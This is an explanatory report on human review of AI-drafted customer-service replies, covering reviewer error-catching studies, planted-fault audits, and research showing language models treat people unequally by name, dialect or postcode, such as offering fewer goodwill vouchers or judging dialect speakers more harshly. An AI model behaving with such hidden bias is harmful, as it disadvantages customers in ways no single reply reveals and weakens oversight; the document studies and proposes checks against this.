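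People may barely be able to tell good suggestions from bad ones on hard questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If a rejection counts as a flag, they caught 39 per cent of wrong suggestions and falsely flagged 23 per cent of right ones, a d′ of only about 0.5. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29 per cent of the time.

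### Customer-service staff and simple checks

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 new after-sales agents at Alibaba. In early 2024, the company gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. On average, they sent suggestions unchanged in 22 per cent of their chats and edited them in 7 per cent. Over four weeks, one-click sending rose steadily while editing stayed about the same.

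Nobody planted wrong suggestions, so the experiment didn't measure how often agents catch them. But the results show how easily a company could misjudge such a tool. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale but had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the agents with the highest previous ratings, customer satisfaction fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. A company can't assume that its best agents will be its best reviewers of AI drafts.

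The closest evidence on checking a fee against a price list comes from outside customer service. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen. The workers corrected 82 per cent of errors with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those they could spot only by understanding the rules.

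A customer-service reviewer could show the same pattern. She will probably notice that a draft lists a price as €89 when it is €80 in the price list. She is less likely to notice that the draft uses the fee for a different kind of contract than the customer has, or applies a refund rule that doesn't cover routers.

Workers who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors and scored higher overall, but they also changed more figures that were correct. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57 per cent. Where only 2 per cent of replies are faulty, workers who objected as readily would mostly raise false alarms, so a company shouldn't rush to recruit sceptics.

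### Which remedies work

Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers, but it made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or because the workers were already trying. In another condition, workers who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one. They corrected fewer wrong figures but also changed fewer right ones, which suggests they were more reluctant to make changes, not less able to spot errors. This supports Sterz and colleagues' concern that extra paperwork discourages people from overriding a system. A reject button that sends the draft to someone else for rewriting would remove that deterrent.

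Better information can help reviewers detect errors. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations from an AI raised people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources encouraged them to accept correct answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. In the two online experiments of *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, how well people detected errors in extracted information depended on what they had learned before checking it and how the screen presented it. For the telecoms company, these findings favour showing the relevant line of the price list beside the fee in the draft, instead of the model's justification of the fee.

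*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians that supports highlighting uncertainty. All of them could consult six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. In customer service, the three rating models could also all rely on the same outdated price list and so rate a wrong reply as accurate.

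Other cues can make people judge AI output less accurately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI's plan for a writing task. After statistical adjustment, people who saw "what if" prompts judged the plans more accurately than people who saw no prompt, while people who saw prompts about the plan's assumptions were less accurate than either group.

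That is a reason to test a checklist before relying on it. In principle, a checklist should help most with omissions, because a question such as "Is the customer still in the withdrawal period?" prompts the reviewer to look for something the draft doesn't mention. But if every draft comes with a long list, reviewers could also start clicking through it without checking each item.

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong replies by adding drafts with known faults to the queue, with software blocking any that reviewers approve from reaching a customer. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their catch rate is about 60 per cent, with a plausible range of 46 to 72. Without planted errors, if 2 per cent of ordinary drafts had faults, the company would need about 2,500 drafts to get 50 faults, and would then have to find the ones its reviewers had missed.

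Planting errors may also keep reviewers' thresholds from drifting. In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short period of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. The experiments used pictures, but a telecoms company could try the same method by having reviewers start each shift with ten minutes of drafts, half of them faulty, and immediately showing them what they missed.

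There is less evidence for workload limits. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, with and without time pressure. In about 7 per cent of 560 AI-supported assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't change that rate, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Beck and colleagues found that workers who took longer overlooked fewer errors but also changed more correct figures. Mackworth's results support rotating people off live monitoring after about half an hour. These studies don't establish a maximum number of drafts per hour, so a company would have to find one by measuring what share of wrong replies its reviewers catch at different speeds.

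### When review helps

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, concludes that where an AI outperforms people at a task, human involvement tends to make its decisions less accurate. It is hard for people to know when to overrule the AI. For example, a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time has to recognise the 10 per cent of cases in which a better system is wrong.

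The overview also cites a case where people did help. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied American child-welfare workers who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A software tool gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the family and the report.

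A customer-service reviewer is in a similar position if she can see things that the assistant can't. Suppose the assistant drafts a refusal to refund a router because the return period has expired. The refusal looks correct if the reviewer sees only the draft and the refund rules, but she has a reason to reject it if she can also see that the customer first reported the fault in the second week of that period.

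## How can a generative system treat customers unequally without any one reply showing it?

Replies that are each correct can still add up to unequal treatment. Suppose Emma Bakker and Samira Haddad, two customers of the telecoms company, each ask the assistant to refund a router that failed ten days after the return period ended. The company's rules offer a free repair but no refund, and let the assistant add a €20 voucher as a goodwill gesture. The replies differ only in their last sentence:

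- To Emma: "I'm sorry your router has stopped working. The return period has ended, so I can't refund it, but we'll repair it free of charge. As an apology for the trouble, I've added a €20 voucher to your account."
- To Samira: "I'm sorry your router has stopped working. The return period has ended, so I can't refund it, but we'll repair it free of charge. You can book the repair online at any time."

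Both replies are polite, accurate and within the rules, so a reviewer should approve each one. She would learn little more by comparing them, because the assistant chooses its words partly at random, and Samira might have got the voucher if she had asked an hour later.

The inequality appears only when someone compares totals across many replies. Suppose the assistant refuses 1,000 such requests from customers with names like Emma's and 1,000 from customers with names like Samira's, and offers vouchers to 500 of the first group and 400 of the second. The second group has missed out on 100 vouchers, worth €2,000. But 600 of its customers got no voucher, and 500 would have gone without even at the first group's rate, so nobody can tell which 100 missed out because of their names.

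### What a reader can see

A reader can catch some discrimination in a single reply, such as a slur or a remark that people from a certain country often lie about broken goods. But a smaller credit, a colder tone, a demand for a receipt, or a list of options that leaves out the free repair looks normal unless the reader knows what comparable customers got. A reader with the price list can see that a reply in Turkish gives the wrong fee, but can't tell from that reply alone that the assistant gets fees wrong twice as often in Turkish as in English.

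Stanford researchers asked language models for advice, changing only the names in the requests. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* traces the design to older studies in which two shoppers who differed only in race tried to buy the same car or house. People of Color in Tech (2024) reports that a chatbot in the Stanford study suggested a salary of $79,375 for a lawyer called Tamika and $82,485 for one called Todd, both plausible figures for a lawyer.

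Human staff can produce the same kind of gap. According to Simon Business School, customer-service agents on social media responded to 49.5 per cent of complaints from white customers and 44.8 per cent of those from Black customers. The gap disappeared when customers had no profile picture. No one could have detected it from a single unanswered complaint, because the agents left about half of all complaints unanswered.

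### How a name or a spelling changes a reply

Before the model writes anything, the assistant's software assembles a text containing the company's instructions, the customer's account record, any documents found by a search, and the conversation so far. The model's choice of words depends on all of this, and nothing in the text marks the customer's name as irrelevant to a refund.

The replies to Emma and Samira are identical up to the offer of a repair. The model can then start the next sentence with "As", which leads to the voucher, or "You", which leads to the booking page. If the probability of "As" is 50 per cent with Emma's name in the text and 40 per cent with Samira's, then on average ten fewer in every hundred customers will get the €20 voucher with Samira's name than with Emma's. This can happen without the model writing anything about anyone's origins.

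A customer's name can affect a reply most when the request is ambiguous. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study by OpenAI staff, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for five simple projects "for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. About half of the answers were about teaching when the stored user name was Ashley, compared with 5 per cent when it was Anthony. Each answer was a reasonable reading of the request. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of their chats, whereas a telecoms assistant that opens the customer's account will nearly always have it.

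Dialect and spelling can also affect whether the assistant interprets a question correctly. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with 720 prompts based on Amazon's published example questions. They used software to rewrite the questions in five dialects of English, then removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors in stages. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions, and typing errors widened the gaps.

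Much of the trouble came from prompts that left out the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do. When a prompt asked whether "this jacket" was machine washable but omitted "is", Rufus usually searched for other jackets instead of answering. Questions about a particular product failed 69 per cent of the time (25 of 36) without the verb, compared with 6 per cent (6 of 108) for otherwise identical questions that included it.

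The 36 prompts were variations on a few questions, so the exact rate could differ considerably on others, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. Harvey and colleagues note that because software wrote the dialect versions, the result is evidence of worse service for text in those dialects, not directly for the people who speak them. This test is still the closest of these to ordinary customer service. A reviewer who saw one of the failed replies would recognise a bad answer but probably assume it was a glitch.

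In principle, a postcode works like a name. The model has learned from text that describes some districts as wealthy and others as rough, and the account record shows where the customer lives. Circumstances that the customer states are a more direct signal. A customer who mentions that she is unemployed may get a helpful offer to spread her payments, or a request for payment in advance because unemployment and debt often appear together in the training text.

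### Associations that a model disavows

Two studies of older models measured how far a model's associations can differ from its answers to direct questions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. For example, they had a model continue "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

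When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives among their strongest associations, such as "brilliant", but when given only text in African American English, they produced negative ones, such as "lazy". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent of speakers of standard English.

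Harvey and colleagues criticise part of the material because many of the standard versions came from online workers who, when "translating" tweets, also tidied the punctuation and removed swear words. In over 10 per cent of pairs, the original contained more swearing, which could itself draw a harsher judgement. Hofmann and colleagues had tested whether models respond negatively to any dialect or any messy text, and found that this couldn't adequately explain the stereotypes. They also got similar results with tweets that weren't translations of each other. Some of the gap may still come from swearing and informality, but customers write informally too, and a company shouldn't want its assistant to treat them as less honest for that reason either.

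Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test of implicit bias for language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They gave a model two group labels and a list of words, and asked it to attach one label to each word. In one example, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. Yet on a standard test that asked, for example, which of two people had committed an offence, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information 98 per cent of the time. The team tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 with more than 33,000 prompts, and found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

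They then tested decisions. A model wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and had to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Decisions like this disadvantaged the stereotyped group for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the biases were weaker than in the word test.

These comparisons forced a choice between two people, but an assistant usually deals with one customer at a time. GPT-4 showed minimal differences between groups on 70 yes-or-no decisions about individuals. The study therefore gives no estimate of how many vouchers Samira's group would lose. It is more relevant to tasks where the telecoms company has a model rank customers, such as deciding whom a technician should visit first.

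### Training, tuning, instructions and documents

A language model learns which words tend to occur together, and stereotypes are partly patterns of that kind. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even simple programs that represent words by the words that appear near them reproduce people's implicit biases when trained on ordinary text. Hofmann and colleagues give websites that parody African American speech as an example of a source of stereotypes. Developers also filter harmful material out of the training text, and Harvey and colleagues say these filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. That can leave a model with less text to learn from in the dialects it already handles worst.

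Developers then tune the model, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives that the models openly associated with African Americans rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The favourability of the adjectives that the dialect evoked barely changed, from about −1.1 to −1.0, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers' explanation is that the people who build the training examples know about open racism and include examples against it, but don't include any that teach the model to treat speakers of both dialects equally.

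*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning increased implicit bias. When a word such as "black" could mean either a colour or a race, tuned models were less likely to represent race internally, which probably kept their safeguards from activating. Eloundou and colleagues, however, found that tuning greatly reduced harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers. The findings are compatible because Eloundou and colleagues examined answers to everyday requests, while the other two teams examined associations. Tuning seems to work best on the kinds of output that developers train and test, and few developers are likely to have tested who gets a goodwill voucher from a telecoms company.

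The company's instructions determine how much these associations can affect a reply. "Offer a voucher where appropriate" leaves the choice to the model's probabilities, while "Offer a €20 voucher whenever you refuse a refund for a router less than a year old" leaves almost no choice. An instruction to ask for proof if a story seems doubtful is riskier still, because the model must judge credibility from a short text, much as in the invented trials. "Take special care of valuable customers" may lead it to guess a customer's income from her address.

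The documents a system retrieves can lead to unequal treatment even if the model treats everyone alike. The assistant's search function looks for passages that resemble the customer's message. "My router is faulty" may bring up the page on compensation, while "router ain't workin" may bring up only the page on restarting it. The second customer gets a correct answer, but from a page that doesn't mention vouchers. Turkish speakers may face the same problem if the company has translated its repair instructions into Turkish but not its compensation rules. Rufus also combines a model with a search function, so either could have caused its failures. Harvey and colleagues suggest finding the cause by building a copy of a chatbot and changing one component at a time.

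Bias can also arise later. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that form new biases as they try out options. This could matter if the telecoms company lets its assistant adjust offers according to which customers stayed. If the first few customers from one group happened to leave despite a voucher, the assistant might stop offering vouchers to that group and so never get the evidence that would correct its mistake.

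### Newer models and everyday requests

Newer models still show implicit associations. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applied the word test to a variety of Dutch street language. All seven models linked its words to names common among people with a migration background, and standard Dutch words to other names. The link was strongest in larger, newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and minimal in the smaller Qwen3-30B. Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups in the prompt strengthened the link, although the explanation by Sun and colleagues suggests that mentioning them openly should activate the safeguards.

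The link may partly reflect who speaks Straattaal, and a model isn't treating customers unequally just by learning that pattern. The link becomes a problem if a customer who writes in street language then gets a worse offer, which a word test can't measure. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found such associations in some models but not in others, and warns against treating neutral-seeming output as proof that a model has no bias.

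Having a model reason before it answers can reduce implicit bias, but only in some cases, as the title of *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* indicates. A follow-up question can also expose bias. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT produced stereotyped word pairs and immediately pointed out the bias in them when the user asked, "Could you be wrong?" That bias was visible in the list of pairs, but if the telecoms company asked the same question about the reply to Samira, the reply on its own would contain nothing to point out.

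The most reassuring evidence comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who took real requests to ChatGPT and generated answers with different stored names. In a sample of 100,000 chats, they found no statistically significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers between women's and men's names or between names typical of four racial groups. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rated the answers.

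They also measured harmful gender stereotypes. If answers vary at random, a woman will sometimes get the stereotypically female answer by chance, and a man will get it equally often, so the team subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. The remainder averaged well under 1 per cent in each of nine subject areas and was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. Replies to users with women's names also used slightly simpler language, in about 53 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

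These results make it unlikely that a customer's name has a large effect on the quality of ordinary answers. They are weaker evidence about discretionary benefits, because people mostly asked ChatGPT for help with texts and questions, and it had no vouchers to give. The test also changed only the name, although Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups write in different ways and about different topics. Rufus failed on differences of this kind. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but OpenAI still included this kind of fairness test in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6.

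The OECD's *AI Chatbots Exhibit Systematic Bias in Judging Users, Study Finds* (2026) summarises research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in which ChatGPT and Gemini showed amplified and consistent demographic biases in decisions about people, such as lending. A small bias can matter more when one assistant applies it in all 200,000 conversations a month than when the work is split among fifty employees with different habits, some of which cancel out.

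The bias can also run in an unexpected direction. In a hiring experiment that Knowledge at Wharton describes, researchers changed only the names and pronouns in CVs and interview transcripts, and the models rated women and people of colour above white men. The bias in the Stanford salary example went the other way. A telecoms company therefore can't infer from either result which customers its own assistant treats worse. It has to measure how the assistant treats different groups and look for gaps in both directions.

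### Which differences are legitimate

Not every difference between groups is a fault to remove. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) argues that language models depend on learned asymmetries in order to work at all. An assistant that ignored every sign of who was writing would answer a Turkish question in English and send an outage notice for the wrong town. The same piece of information can support both a useful difference and an unjustified one:

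| What the assistant knows | Difference that helps the customer | Difference without a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| She writes in Turkish | It answers in Turkish | It leaves out the free repair |
| Her spelling makes the question unclear | It asks what she means | It demands a receipt that others needn't send |
| Her name | It addresses her correctly | It offers her a voucher less often |
| Her postcode | It tells her about a local fault | It gives her a smaller credit for the same fault |
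| She has lost her job | It offers to spread her payments | It assumes she is lying about the router |

In each row, the first difference is based on something the customer needs, while the second changes what she gets or has to prove for reasons unrelated to her request. Differences in style are harder to classify. Simpler language helps a customer who has asked for it, but her name doesn't show that she wants it, and an engineer called Ashley may need the technical details.

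The company has to write down which outcomes should be equal, and for whom, because software can't settle these questions by comparing replies. It would flag the Turkish answer along with the missing voucher. The company might state that customers with the same fault and type of contract should hear about the same remedies, be asked for the same proof, get vouchers at the same rate and receive correct answers equally often in every language it supports. Replies can then vary in wording, length and language.

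Whether two groups get vouchers at the same rate depends on which customers are counted. Suppose the assistant gives a voucher to every customer who asks for one and to nobody else. Among customers with a broken router, 60 per cent ask in one group and 30 per cent in another, perhaps because many in the second group are new to the country and don't know that companies give such vouchers. The voucher rate is then 100 per cent in both groups among customers who ask, but 60 per cent and 30 per cent among all those with a broken router. The company will find nothing wrong with this if it regards the voucher as an answer to a request, but if it regards the voucher as compensation for the fault, the assistant should offer it without waiting for the customer to ask.

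## Do human reviewers catch discrimination?

Reviewers might let discrimination through even if a company showed them what comparable customers got, instead of having them judge each reply on its own. In two large experiments, people compared applicants side by side and could see signs of each one's gender, nationality or race, but biased advice from an AI still changed whom they chose.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

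The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Human resources professionals chose whom to hire, and banking professionals chose whom to lend to.

The applicants were real people whose performance the researchers already knew. Some months earlier, 528 members of the public in the two countries had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also played a trust game, in which each received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two simple prediction programs, which were not language models. One, built to be fair, predicted performance from age, education,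 income and an interview score. The other also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair AI, and a third had the discriminatory one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so a participant might see that a man had two pluses for his gender and a woman had two minuses. The researchers told participants with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they didn't. Participants' pay depended on their choices, with human resources staff earning more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers receiving what their borrower had paid back.

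The warning did not change how closely people followed the AI. With both versions, even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Participants also rated the two versions as equally fair.

This weak influence still changed the outcome. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the discriminatory AI. The team's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), finds the shift against women only among male participants. The discriminatory AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI took no account of nationality, but German participants who used it continued to favour Germans.

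EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's official summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but it compared people who had a biased AI with people who had none. A company that already uses a biased AI needs to know whether adding people helps. It probably did in the experiment, because men would have had a much larger advantage if participants had always followed the discriminatory AI. But participants ignored the fair AI just as often, so they weren't singling out the discriminatory advice.

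Ignoring the AI also cost participants money. On their own, they chose applicants who performed no better than applicants picked at random. Bankers with the discriminatory AI got back 110 units on average and would have got 120 by following it. The second figure overstates how well the AI would do, because it had learned from the same applicants, but it still illustrates an awkward conflict, since the discriminatory version was also the more accurate one.

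### Employers' interests and missing guidance

The JRC team interviewed 13 of the participants about their reasoning. Most put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge company guidelines. One German banker found it economically understandable that the AI graded people by nationality. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," the banker said. Others said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

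Of all the participants in the experiment, 71 per cent worked for a company with a diversity policy. But most of the interviewees didn't know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They asked for clearer guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI. They also wanted to know how their decisions had turned out, so they could tell whether they or the AI had judged better. Many believed they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, but the experiment provided no evidence that they were.

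Thirteen volunteers can't represent all professionals, but their answers are relevant to the "fitting intentions" that Sterz and colleagues list among the conditions for oversight. At the telecoms company, a reviewer whose manager praises her for keeping voucher costs down has little reason to question a reply that omits a voucher. If the assistant omits vouchers more often for some customers than for others, she may see each omission as money saved.

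### Online workers who were not warned

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger reliance on AI. The researchers analysed 1,526 résumé-screening decisions by 528 online workers in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The researchers matched these four for quality and signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage groups. They made the fifth candidate plainly unqualified to check that participants were paying attention.

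The team discarded any decision that included the unqualified candidate, so every remaining selection had either a white or a non-white majority of two to one.

Participants first decided without AI, then with three sets of recommendations made up by the researchers. The neutral set recommended one white and one non-white candidate. The moderately biased sets copied the racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking résumés, or reversed them. The severely biased sets recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

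Without AI, 49 per cent of the selections for high-status jobs had a white majority, and the figure was the same with neutral AI recommendations. It rose to 90 per cent when the severely biased AI favoured white candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it favoured candidates of other races. Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly. When the AI favoured white candidates 74 per cent of the time, 75 per cent of the selections favoured them too. Selections for low-status jobs also moved strongly towards whichever race the severely biased AI favoured.

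Someone who followed the AI completely still had to add one candidate it hadn't recommended, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the people selected were white. The difference between equally qualified candidates was still large. A white candidate's chance of an interview rose from about 75 per cent to 95, while a non-white candidate's fell from about 75 per cent to 55.

Participants with a low opinion of the AI resisted some of its biases but not others. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by only 4 per cent on average when severe bias matched a common stereotype, with white candidates recommended for high-status jobs and the others for low-status ones. Their choices shifted by 49 per cent when equally severe bias ran against the stereotype. One explanation is that people resist a bias they recognise but miss one they don't expect.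 That would be a problem in customer service, because an assistant's bias may run in an unexpected direction.

### Why one group followed the AI and the other didn't

The two studies seem to contradict each other. One found people following the AI little more often than chance, while in the other they followed it nearly all the time. But the conditions differed in almost every respect:

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
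|---|---|---|
| Participants | Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | Online workers in the United States |
| Choice | One of two applicants who could differ in six characteristics | Three of five candidates, four of them about equally qualified |
| Form of the advice | Grades for each applicant and each characteristic | Recommended or not recommended |
| Pay | Depended on how the chosen applicant performed | A flat $8.65 |
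| Warning about bias | Yes | No; the researchers hid the purpose of the study |
| Reliance | Higher-graded applicant chosen about 55 per cent of the time | Favoured race in the majority up to 90 per cent of the time |

The gap most likely comes from the kind of choice participants faced. When four candidates are about equally good and time is short, following a recommendation is an easy way to break the tie and seems to have no downside. By contrast, the JRC's participants compared people who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and they had already said which of these mattered to them. They often had their own reasons to disagree with the AI, and could see where they disagreed from its separate grades.

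The warning is a weaker explanation, because participants didn't follow the discriminatory AI less than the fair one. Talk of discrimination may still have made them wary of both, since every AI in the JRC experiment came with a statement about it. Pay doesn't explain the gap well either. The professionals would have earned more by following the AI, but they never learned how their choices had turned out.

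Professional experience may have played a part, though experts also followed wrong advice in the medical experiments described earlier. Separating these causes would require changing one condition at a time, for example by giving professionals equally qualified applicants to assess. Neither experiment appears to have been repeated directly. Another reason to repeat Wilson and colleagues' experiment is that they had to drop 429 decisions because of an error in how often the AI recommended some candidates.

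A reviewer at the telecoms company has a reason to object when a draft conflicts with something she knows, such as when it refuses a refund although the customer reported the fault in time. Samira's draft, which offers a free repair but no voucher, gives her no such reason, because the rules allow the reply with or without a voucher. Her choice is then much like one between equally good candidates, and the AI's suggestion is likely to decide which version is sent.

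### Reviewers' own preferences

People may also accept an AI's advice when it matches what they already believe and reject it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several earlier studies of it, including one by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that officials who deal with the public trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

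The JRC's results partly fit this pattern. The discriminatory AI favoured men, and it swayed male participants more than female ones. But participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without AI as with either the fair or the discriminatory version. The researchers had wondered whether even a fair AI might help people discriminate more precisely by giving them an unbiased starting point to adjust, but they found no sign of this.

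Those preferences were widespread. Before they saw any applicants, only 17 per cent of participants called gender irrelevant, and only 10 per cent called nationality irrelevant. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. What participants said about themselves also didn't reliably match what they did. Slightly more than half said they preferred male applicants, yet without AI the participants as a whole chose women more often. Those who reported relying on the AI didn't follow it more closely than the rest. A company therefore can't rely on its reviewers' own accounts to find out whether they treat customers equally.

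People can still discriminate when an AI's output is balanced. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people chose from candidate lists that an AI had balanced by gender. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted where people had strong preferences.

Reviewers at the telecoms company have less room for such preferences than someone who is hiring, because they mostly approve or correct text. Their preferences can still matter where they have discretion. Suppose reviewers check the 1,000 refusals drafted for Emma's group, 500 of which include a voucher, and the 1,000 drafted for Samira's group, 400 of which include one. If they reverse the voucher decision in every tenth draft for reasons unrelated to the customer, the totals become 500 and 420, and the gap shrinks only from 100 vouchers to 80.

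Now suppose that reviewers only add vouchers, and do so when a customer's message moves them. They add a voucher to one in ten of the first group's drafts that lack one, and to one in twenty of the second group's. The totals become 550 and 430, so the gap grows to 120, even though no reviewer has broken a rule and everyone who gets an extra voucher benefits.

### When people make an AI's choices fairer

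The best evidence on the other side comes from real recruiting. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates for each job, which they can use or skip. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

The selection ratio is the rate at which women were selected divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal treatment. If recruiters had contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have averaged 0.699, or about 70 women for every 100 men from equally large pools. Among the candidates that recruiters actually chose from the AI's lists, it was 0.791. When recruiters used the list and then searched for more people themselves, the ratio for everyone they contacted was 0.854. In jobs where they skipped the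 list, it was 0.813.

The recruiters chose when to use the AI, often according to how difficult a job seemed, so the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 may come from differences between the jobs. The recruiters' improvement on the AI's choices is more convincing, because it also appears within the jobs where they used the list. In those jobs, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710. Women were still less likely to be contacted than men. Part of that gap may reflect which jobs Jobindex was filling, since the calculation used all available CVs, not only those of suitable candidates.

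The recruiters probably didn't achieve this by spotting discrimination, because Jobindex hides names, photos, birth dates and gender in its search results. The AI may have learned its bias from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. More plausibly, the recruiters judged suitability differently from the AI and looked more closely at the people they were about to contact. The ratio rose at each step, from the candidates they saw on the AI's list, to those they clicked on, to those they contacted.

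Review can therefore dilute an AI's bias if reviewers have their own information and use it independently. A customer-service reviewer who only reads the draft adds little such information. Reviewers are more like the Danish recruiters when they open the account, work out what the customer should get, and then compare their answer with the draft.

Wilson and colleagues cite four other studies on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias, and call the findings inconsistent. In one of them, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) studied 260 people who used an AI that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. Those who noticed the bias relied on the AI less. That is encouraging, but bias is difficult to notice when each reply looks reasonable.

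### Bias training and warning displays

Companies often train staff to notice bias, and many courses use an implicit association test. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories, as a sign of which categories they associate with each other. Wilson and colleagues gave participants a five-minute test about race and social status, some before the résumé task and some after it.

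Participants who took the test first selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13 per cent more often. They chose more Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. In the comparison with Asian candidates, they chose fewer of them for low-status jobs.

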